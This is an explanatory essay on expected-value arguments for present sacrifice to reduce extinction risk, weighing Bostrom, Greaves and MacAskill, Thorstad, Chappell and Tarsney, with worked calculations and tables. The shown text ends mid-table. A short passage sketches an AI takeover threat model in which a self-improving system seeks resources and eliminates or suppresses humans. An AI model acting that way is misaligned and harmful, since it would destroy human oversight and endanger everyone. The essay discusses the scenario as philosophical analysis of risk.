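# Expected Value, Extinction Risk from AI and Present Sacrifice When the Far Future Is Unpredictable

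## The expected-value argument for present sacrifice

In moral philosophy, the expected-value argument for reducing extinction risk holds that people now living should make modest sacrifices to make humanity's survival more likely. Far more people could live in the future than are alive today, and none of them will live if humanity dies out. Even a small reduction in the chance of extinction therefore has a very large benefit on average, which justifies a modest sacrifice today. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the argument its best-known early form in 2003. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers at Oxford, worked out a fuller version in 2021. Much of the present debate is about artificial intelligence (AI) since, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, many of the argument's defenders consider AI the leading danger to humanity's future this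 century.

In this debate, present sacrifice means that people alive today give up money or other benefits, or accept delays, to lower extinction risk. These sacrifices vary greatly in size. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), a bill from US senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and ban the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) until a federal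 regulator establishes safety rules.

### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a homeowner can spend $40 to insulate an outdoor pipe before winter. A bare pipe has a 5% chance of bursting, and a burst costs $2,000 to repair. Insulation lowers the chance to 1%. It therefore cuts the expected repair bill from $100 (5% of $2,000) to $20, and because this $80 saving exceeds the $40 cost, insulating the pipe has the higher expected value. Yet in 96 winters out of 100 the insulation will make no difference, because the pipe would have survived without it or will burst despite it. The argument about extinction has the same structure, with a far smaller probability and a far larger loss.

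*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, defines the expected loss from an event as the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. The formula doesn't include a value for humanity's future, so anyone applying it to extinction has to supply one. People who agree on every fact about the risk can still disagree about that value.

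### Extinction, existential catastrophe and whose loss counts

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Billions of people might survive a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. Public discussion often confuses the two terms. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when insiders state their "p(doom)", their guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A p(doom) figure is therefore not always an estimate of extinction risk.

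How bad extinction would be depends on whose loss counts. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If everyone alive today lived out a full and comfortable life but nobody had any more children, extinction would be bad on this view only to the extent that it saddened or inconvenienced the last generation, because people who never exist lose nothing. On an impersonal view, additional good lives make the world better, so the same extinction would be an enormous loss. Total utilitarianism, the most familiar impersonal view, measures the value of an outcome by the total welfare in it. A sudden extinction that killed eight billion people would be bad on both views, but the deaths would be most of the loss on a person-affecting view and a tiny fraction of it on an impersonal one.

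*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future, over thousands or even millions of years, is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism adds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions. A person can reject both views and still want to prevent extinction, for the same reasons that people want to prevent wars.

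Axios separates two broad worries about AI. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to develop a bioweapon, or they could lose control of the AI itself. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) sketches how a loss of control might happen. A system about as capable as a human could design a better version of itself, which could then design a better one, and so on until the result was a superintelligence. Whatever its goal, more resources and protection from interference would help it, so it would have an incentive to take over and to eliminate or permanently suppress human beings. It would probably succeed because it would be so much more capable than they are. Optimists, according to the L.A. Times, answer that even the strongest AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easier to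 stop.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. If humanity survives, the future could hold a vast amount of value.
2. Extinction would lose that value.
3. Some act open to people now would lower the probability of extinction.
4. The cost of that act is small compared with the expected value it protects.
5. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

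It follows that people now living should do the act and bear its cost.

Let V be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, r the amount by which the act lowers the probability of extinction, and C the value of what is sacrificed. The expected gain is r × V, so the act is worthwhile when r × V is greater than C, or equivalently when r is greater than C/V. The larger V is, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify a given sacrifice. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a simple way to estimate V. They assume only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which makes 10¹⁷ people, and 0.1% of that is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion expected lives. Any reduction in extinction risk greater than one in a hundred billion would then justify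 a sacrifice equal in value to a thousand lives.

Critics have attacked every premise. The vast future in premise 1 exists only if humanity also survives the dangers of later centuries. If the hazard rate (the probability of extinction per century, given survival so far) stays high, V is much smaller than estimates like Greaves and MacAskill's, an objection raised by the philosopher David Thorstad. Premise 2 fails on a person-affecting view, at least for the part of V that consists of people who would never exist. It also faces a difficulty specific to AI, because human extinction might not destroy everything of value if AI systems outlived humanity and had good lives of their own.

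Unpredictability matters for premise 3 because an act that people intend as protection may raise the risk or have other distant effects just as large. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay from within the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good), gives the example that technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth might also let a state push one towards its enemies. Cluelessness, as philosophers use the word here, means having no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possible outcomes, or grasping them too coarsely to evaluate them. Both cast doubt on premise 3, or at least on the step from "this lowers extinction risk" to "this does more good than harm".

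Someone who grants all this can still dispute premise 4, because slowing AI would also delay whatever medicines and other benefits it brings, and some people would die waiting for them. Premise 5 faces two objections. The first is that it can require a large and certain sacrifice for a minute chance of an enormous good, which philosophers call fanaticism. The second is that it assumes there is a single expected value to maximise. A person whose degree of belief is a range of probabilities instead of one number (an imprecise credence) may get a positive expected value from one end of the range and a negative one from the other.

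### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (*Utilitas*, 2003) adopts the impersonal view for most of its length. It starts from the loss of resources as stars burn with nobody to use their energy. A civilisation that had spread through space could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so each moment of delay in spreading permanently loses some of those lives. Bostrom sets out to estimate this loss conservatively.

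The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom uses estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could therefore power the equivalent of 10²⁵ human minds at once, and 10¹³ stars could power 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost with each century of delay. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

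Many readers will doubt that a computer simulation of a person is a person, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological humans. If the region around an average star could sustain ten billion (10¹⁰) of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives.

Bostrom argues that a civilisation loses much more by never settling space than by settling it late, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that human decisions can cause or prevent last for years or decades. He therefore rejects the case for haste that these numbers seem to support. On that view, if one second is worth ten trillion lives, any invention or economic policy that brings space settlement forward by a second does more good than almost anything else a person could do.

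The comparison needs only one multiplication. Say that a civilisation, once it has spread, produces value at a rate of v per year for T years. A delay of d years costs d × v. Lowering the probability of extinction by r gains r × T × v. The two are equal when d = r × T. With T at one billion years and r at one percentage point,

1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years.

Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom writes "over 10 million years" because galaxies last more than one billion years.

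The rate v drops out of the formula, so the comparison is the same whether a second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives, 10¹³ lives or one. Safety takes priority over speed because of a ratio between two lengths of time, although the star count supplies the essay's title and its most striking figures. By the same formula, delaying the whole future by a year is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than one in a billion. A six-week delay, like Anthropic's, needs a reduction of only about one in nine billion, even if every later event also arrives six weeks late.

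This argument depends entirely on T, the time civilisation can expect to last, and that estimate deserves more suspicion than the star count usually gets. If T were only 10,000 years, cutting risk by one percentage point would justify 100 years of delay instead of 10 million. That would still be a long delay by the technology industry's standards, but the gap between the value of safety and the value of speed would no longer be astronomical.

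Bostrom concludes that, in practice, a total utilitarian should maximise expected welfare by following the rule "Minimize existential risk!" The conclusion also holds for any non-utilitarian view that adds up the good in different lives without counting a person's welfare for less because many others are happy, and that does not discount welfare because it comes later. Bostrom thinks it would survive even some discounting. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom accepts that speed also matters in its own right, because people alive today can die of old age while they wait. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the end or permanent crippling of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which leaves open whether an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would count as a loss or a continuation.

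### Greaves and MacAskill's figures

Greaves and MacAskill compare safety with the other good that the same money could do, rather than with speed as Bostrom did, which makes their version easier to test. Their paper, released as a working paper in 2021 and published in 2025 as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, defends strong longtermism. Insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions save a life for about $4,000 on average, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill take that as roughly the most good that money can reliably do over the next hundred years or so. They then look for spending that does more good through its effects beyond that period.

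Greaves and MacAskill first need to estimate the number of future people. They borrow a set of scenarios that range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years like a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The expected number weights each scenario by its probability, so it depends almost wholly on the biggest scenarios that one does not rule out. A credence of 0.01% in biological humans settling the Milky Way (10³⁶ lives) adds 10³² to the expected number by itself. Pessimism has much less effect, as even a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill settle on a main estimate of 10²⁴ and say that any reasonable estimate must be at least that high. Because they do not want the case to depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, they also repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸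 and with 10¹⁴, the latter giving no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

The calculation for asteroids is fairly easy to check. Given the surveys NASA has already done, the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying these three figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹². Finding practically all the remaining large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even this tiny reduction, multiplied by 10²⁴ lives, comes to about 300,000 lives.

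They have much less to go on for AI, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction over the coming century, and they assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, which is one in a trillion for each $100. Their estimates for the different kinds of spending, including their figure for pandemics, compare as follows.

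| Expected lives saved (or equivalent) per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

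With 10²⁴ or 10¹⁸ future lives, spending to reduce the risks from asteroids, pandemics or AI beats spending on bednets. With 10¹⁴, asteroid spending falls far short of bednets, pandemic spending comes in slightly below them, and only AI spending still beats them, by a factor of 4,000. For a cautious reader who doesn't count on space settlement, the case for long-term spending therefore depends on AI, where the evidence is thinnest.

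The 0.1% probability of an AI catastrophe looks low beside AI researchers' own estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The other input, that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of catastrophes, is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement, with no survey behind it. They calculate that their result would be overturned if there were 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% probability of catastrophe and only 0.001% of catastrophes prevented per billion dollars. Each $100 would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets would. They call that combination unreasonable but concede that this is contentious. It is hard to be sure they are right about the share of catastrophes prevented,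 because nobody has ever observed an AI catastrophe being prevented and measured what that cost.

The AI row also measures something slightly different from the other two. In many takeover scenarios the AI builds a large and long-lasting civilisation, perhaps full of digital minds, so the number of future beings stays high and the question is how well their lives go. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as a strength, because someone who thinks that missing future lives are no loss may still care whether the beings who do exist are miserable. But it also means that their figure covers existential catastrophe in the wide sense and is not a direct estimate of the value of preventing extinction.

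On the main estimate of 10²⁴ expected lives, spending $100 to reduce existential risk by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ does as much good as spending it on bednets. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* points out that spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower existential risk by about five parts in a thousand trillion would then be as good as spending it on bednets. Some readers will find this hard to accept. The essay supports work on existential risk and objects only to a standard so low that almost any speculative project meets it.

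### What is best and what people must do

The claims so far have been about which acts are best, which is a separate question from whether anyone must do them. A person might agree that giving away half of their income would produce the best results and still deny that morality requires it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore distinguish axiological strong longtermism, a thesis about the value of acts, from deontic strong longtermism, a thesis about what people ought to do. The axiological thesis is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future.

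Greaves and MacAskill need a further argument to get from a claim about which option is best to a claim about what people ought to do, because common morality limits the pursuit of good results. It forbids some acts, such as torture, even when they would do good, and it allows people some freedom to favour their own lives and families. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no such prohibition applies and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They then argue that decisions about charitable spending and careers in rich countries meet those conditions. For example, a person who has already decided to give away $10,000 gives up little by sending it to one cause instead of another.

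They acknowledge that the case for present sacrifice is less clear when a person must decide how much to give in total, or when a society must decide how much to take from people now living for the sake of people later on. They answer that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, society today is nowhere near it. That seems right about what governments and foundations currently spend on preventing extinction, but it does not establish where the limit is, or whether a long halt to a technology with large medical benefits would exceed it.

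One objection is that an act can be best without being required, because small benefits to each of a very large number of people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. The expected benefit to any one other person was tiny, yet in at least some such cases people clearly ought to act. They admit in a footnote that the comparison may not be close enough, because none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. A government that moved money from fighting malaria to AI safety would come much closer to passing up such a chance.

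All of these figures also apply only to the next dollar at present levels of spending, which are very low, so multiplying the value of the first billion dollars by a thousand does not give the value of a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, not the more expansive form that people often take them to support.

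### The unpredictability objection and two replies

The most common objection is that nobody can predict how present acts will affect the distant future. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* asks whether NATO countries should have held back from supporting Ukraine to avoid a nuclear war with Russia. Holding back might have lowered the risk at the time but raised it later by teaching other rulers that nuclear threats work. Similar doubts arise about almost any attempt to steer events over centuries, and we get no feedback from the distant future to show who was right. If an act's distant effects are as likely to be bad as good, or if nobody can say which is more likely, multiplying them by 10²⁴ does not strengthen the case for the act. Greaves and MacAskill, who list this problem, known as cluelessness, among the weakest points in their own case, answer that work on AI safety is surely more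 likely to succeed than to backfire.

One reply from defenders of present sacrifice is that the danger from AI is near, so preventing it takes no knowledge of the distant future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%, the L.A. Times reported. If the risk is that high, people have reason to act for their own sake and their children's. The writers Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias have similarly argued that longtermism makes little practical difference here, because near-term existential risk is high enough to justify action whatever the far future is worth.

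The other reply is that extinction is permanent. Most effects of present acts fade or get lost among other causes, which philosophers call washout. Greaves and MacAskill argue that extinction is an exception because it is a persistent state, one that the world will stay in for an extremely long time after entering it. If humanity dies out, it will almost certainly not evolve again. Someone could then judge whether preventing extinction matters in a million years' time without forecasting the politics or technology of that age. They would only need to know that there will be no people then if humanity dies out, and that if it survives there may be a great many, living lives that are on the whole worth having.

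## Later risks and the value of surviving this century

Preventing extinction this century does not guarantee that anyone will be alive in a million years, because humanity would still have to survive every century after this one. Surviving now is worth less if humanity will probably die out soon afterwards, just as curing a patient's pneumonia does less good if they also have a cancer that will kill them within months. This is a problem for defenders of present sacrifice. Many of them think the danger today is very high, and whatever makes the present so dangerous may make later centuries dangerous too.

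### Thorstad's simple model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad analyses the problem using a model from Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Here r is the risk itself, not the amount by which an act lowers it.

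A century counts only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through this century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, counted from today, is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the extinction risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

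Now suppose an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The act is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v.

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the value of halving it for this century alone doesn't depend on how high it is. Halving a 20% risk saves humanity in ten cases out of a hundred, and halving a 2% risk saves it in only one. But survivors can expect five more centuries if the risk stays at 20% and 50 if it stays at 2%, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century in expectation either way.

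In this model, greater danger doesn't make protection more valuable, although people usually assume it does. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only as much as one century. Lowering the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Halving a 20% risk is probably much harder than halving a 2% risk, so it may be fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. That comparison weakens the pessimist's case further. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 0.2%.

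### One cut, two futures

Take an act that lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19%. If the risk is 20% in every later century for ever, survival is worth five centuries, this one plus an expected four more. The act adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, so it is worth

1% × 5 = 0.05 centuries.

Now let the risk fall to 0.01% per century after this one. Survivors can then expect another 9,999 centuries, which makes 10,000 with this one, and the same act is worth

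1% × 10,000 = 100 centuries.

That is 2,000 times as much, although the act and the present danger are the same in both cases.

The difference matters for Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. Suppose ten billion people live in each century. If the risk stays at 20%, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, far fewer than the 10¹⁴ in their most cautious calculation. They assume that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. That $100 would then save 0.05 lives instead of 100, only twice as many as it would save if spent on bednets.

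That comparison is a little unfair to the pessimist, because it still uses Greaves and MacAskill's low 0.1% estimate of AI risk. If AI accounts for half of the 20%, and a billion dollars still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, $100 saves five lives. If the future is permanently dangerous, the expected number of future lives is no longer astronomical, but that alone doesn't show that bednets are the better buy.

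### Growth and lasting protection

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because they hold more people or happier ones. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting the risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/r, so a cut from 20% to 19% is worth a quarter of this century's value. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth f × v(2 − r)/r², or 2.25 times this century's value. If it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction at once, the cut is worth about 30 times this century's value. Faster growth makes the cut worth more, but it also makes that worth fall more steeply as the estimated risk rises. Under quadratic growth, the value of a given fractional cut falls roughly with the square of the risk.

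If value instead grows exponentially, by at least 25% a century, the expected value of the future is infinite even at a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to last indefinitely. If income per head grew by 2.1% a year from $12,000, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He also doubts that cubic growth will start soon enough to matter, and notes that demographers expect the human population to shrink.

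The simple model also assumes that people can affect only this century's risk. An institution founded now might protect several later centuries too, but even abolishing all risk for the next ten centuries would be worth only ten centuries. If the starting risk were 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth would be worth just five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to think of anything people could do today that would still have that effect in a thousand centuries' time.

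### "Mistakes in the moral mathematics"

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that several well-known estimates go wrong by leaving out such considerations. In one, Bostrom (2013) claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, even if humanity never left the Earth. He imagined a population of a billion lasting a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives, and multiplied that by the reduction in risk, one in a hundred million.

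The multiplication works only if the act gives humanity a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving all ten million of those centuries. Even that small a chance requires a risk of about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists give for this century. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, but argues that it is misleading because it presents an enormous fall in the risk per century as a tiny change in the risk over the whole period, most of which people now living cannot influence.

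His next example concerns background risk, the chance that something else causes extinction. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion on protection against pandemics and biological weapons. They assumed that the spending would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that such a catastrophe would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life (ten billion people for a million years). They did not account for other causes of extinction during those million years.

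On one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk, saving a year of life costs between $18 and $50. Thorstad recalculates the cost with a total risk of 20% per century and gets between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Even on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of biological risk, the cost with both changes is between $250 and $1,000, which is still more than the charities need.

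Thorstad's remaining objection is that calculations like these assume billions of people for as long as humanity lasts, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion. A smaller population would lower v, the value of each century, whatever the level of risk.

### The time of perils

This changes if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering technologies that could destroy them. Some would learn to limit their use of them and survive, while others would perish.

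It is not enough for the danger to end eventually. Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is at most v. Almost all the value comes from the part after it, which is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the N − 1 dangerous centuries that follow, times the value of safety. For the cut from 20% to 19%, the formula gives the following values in centuries.

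| Later risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

If the perils last 50 centuries, the safety that follows adds almost nothing to the value of surviving this century, because humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend. But if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

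The length of the dangerous period matters so much only because the assumed risk is so high. Suppose the risk is 1% per century for 50 centuries and 0.01% afterwards. Eliminating this century's risk would then add about 61 centuries to the expected length of the future. A moderate pessimist can therefore place a high value on reducing risk now even if safety is many centuries away, but someone who believes in a 20% risk can do so only if they expect safety soon.

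Safety might come soon if humanity became wiser. Ord, like Sagan, thinks the underlying problem is that human power has grown faster than human wisdom, and he hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, much as a child does in growing up. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to estimate how much such virtues could achieve. If a country with 5% of the world's population became part of a united world, its new government would count the interests of twenty times as many people, which could make safety at most twenty times as important. For India or China, which each hold more than 15% of the world's population, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude larger. Gains in patience may also be limited, because voters may reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

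Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more precise, economic argument in 2020. Pollution often rises as a country gets richer and then falls, because extra consumption matters less to rich people and they have more to lose. He argued that extinction risk could follow the same path. In his model, producing consumer goods raises the risk and producing safety lowers it. Under a range of assumptions, a society that allocates its resources optimally moves enough workers and scientists into safety to drive the risk towards zero.

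Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that the model fits the dangers people fear most. Advances in technology raise the risks from AI and engineered diseases more than consumption does. Safety research can also create new risks, as with technology for deflecting asteroids. And there is little reason to expect the best division of resources, because every country would like the others to pay for the world's safety. This last point is hard to dispute, since the defenders of present sacrifice themselves complain that governments spend far too little on preventing extinction.

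Others hope that settling space will make humanity safe. A second planet would help against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, a tiny part of his total of one in six, and a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably attack a colony on Mars too. Distance might give more protection once people lived around many stars, because nothing can travel faster than light. David Mathers, commenting on an online forum, suggests that the risk could fall below one in 100,000 per century with about 60 expanding colonies. Thorstad accepts that distant descendants might gain some such protection, but expects it to take many millennia. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity will almost certainly not survive that long.

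### Would aligned superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad mentions the most important argument for anyone worried mainly about AI only in a footnote. A superintelligence that shared human values might end the perilous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad says that a paper has no room for the questions this raises, so his doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement do not answer this argument.

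The argument has some force. If the greatest danger of this century is a badly aligned superintelligence, one way to survive is to build a well-aligned one, which might be better than any human government at preventing wars and pandemics. But to yield the 100 centuries in the example, total risk has to stay at 0.01% per century for about a million years. The controlling system would have to keep its values and its power for that long, or hand over to something equally safe. A single entity with that much control could also turn out to be a permanent dictatorship, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

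On the time of perils view, the value of delaying superintelligence depends almost entirely on how much safer the delay makes the eventual transition. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction and that lasting safety follows if it goes well. Banning it for a century and then building it at the same 20% risk gains almost nothing, because humanity still faces the same risk later. If the century of waiting carries even a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of reaching safety falls from 80% to about 79%. If people use the century to lower the later risk from 20% to 15%, the chance rises to about 84%, even with the 1% risk from waiting.

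### How much credence does lasting safety need?

Thorstad calls the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Chappell replies that they don't have to be conclusive, because even a 1% chance that the stakes are enormous makes the expected stakes large. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that people should have some non-trivial credence that humanity will reach a state in which extinction is very unlikely.

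The cut from 20% to 19% shows how far this goes. Give a 1% credence to a future in which the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and 99% to a future in which it stays at 20%. The cut is then worth

1% × 100 + 99% × 0.05 ≈ 1.05 centuries.

This is 21 times what the simple model gives, but only about a hundredth of what the cut would be worth if safety were certain. A 10% credence raises it to about ten centuries, so a modest credence restores only a modest share of the value. But Chappell's reply is stronger than these figures suggest, because the later risk could be much lower than 0.01% per century. If it fell to one in a million per century, surviving this century would be worth about a million centuries, and a 1% credence in that future would make the cut worth 100 centuries.

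The hypothesis of lasting safety holds that extinction risk, which has risen recently, will soon fall almost to nothing and stay there for thousands of centuries. A sceptic can object that few quantities behave like that, and that the burden of proof seems to lie with those who expect it. A defender can answer that the present risk is unusually high. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk was low for most of its history, so a return to a low level is not obviously stranger than a risk that stays at 20%.

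When a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment, Chappell treats the size of the promise as a reason to think it almost certainly false, but he finds astronomical stakes more credible in the case of human survival. That seems fair, because a credence far below 1% that humanity ever becomes safe would need a strong argument, and doubts about three particular routes to safety do not amount to one. But nobody has data that could distinguish 1% from 0.01%, and the value of the act changes by a factor of up to a hundred between them. Mathers, who is less sceptical than Thorstad about very low future risk, agrees with him that if people keep finding ways in which such estimates could be wildly wrong, they should at some point stop trusting them.

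### Tarsney's model

Events other than later extinction could also cancel the benefit of surviving now. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a more general model and uses it to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health programmes, which would save about 333 lives, counted as 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, which would make it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

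Tarsney estimates how much one million dollars could raise humanity's chance of survival. He supposes that if everyone spent the next thousand years working only on this, they could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. One million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the hours that humanity will work in that time, so its share of the one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic and uses it deliberately, to test whether the case for the far future holds under unfavourable assumptions.

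After the thousand years, the benefit lasts until something happens that makes it no longer matter whether humanity survived them. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. It can be negative, such as a war that destroys the civilisation the money helped to save. It can also be positive. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on the Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney assumes that these events happen at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is then e^(−λt), so the expected benefit shrinks by the same proportion each year.

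In the steady-state case, humanity stays on the Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, about as much as today. Multiplying by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years for every year the benefit lasts. To match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, the benefit must last about 83 million years on average, so the threshold rate of nullifying events is 0.000000012 per year. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on the Earth may alone be higher. Even if no nullifying event happened, the existential-risk spending would do only six times as much good as public health before the Earth became uninhabitable, which he puts at 500 million years from now.

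In the expanding case, people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so a benefit that lasts longer is also much larger per year. The threshold is now 0.000135 per year, or about one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly be above or below it. The table shows the value of the existential-risk spending as a multiple of the value of public health.

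| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on the Earth | Humanity expands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
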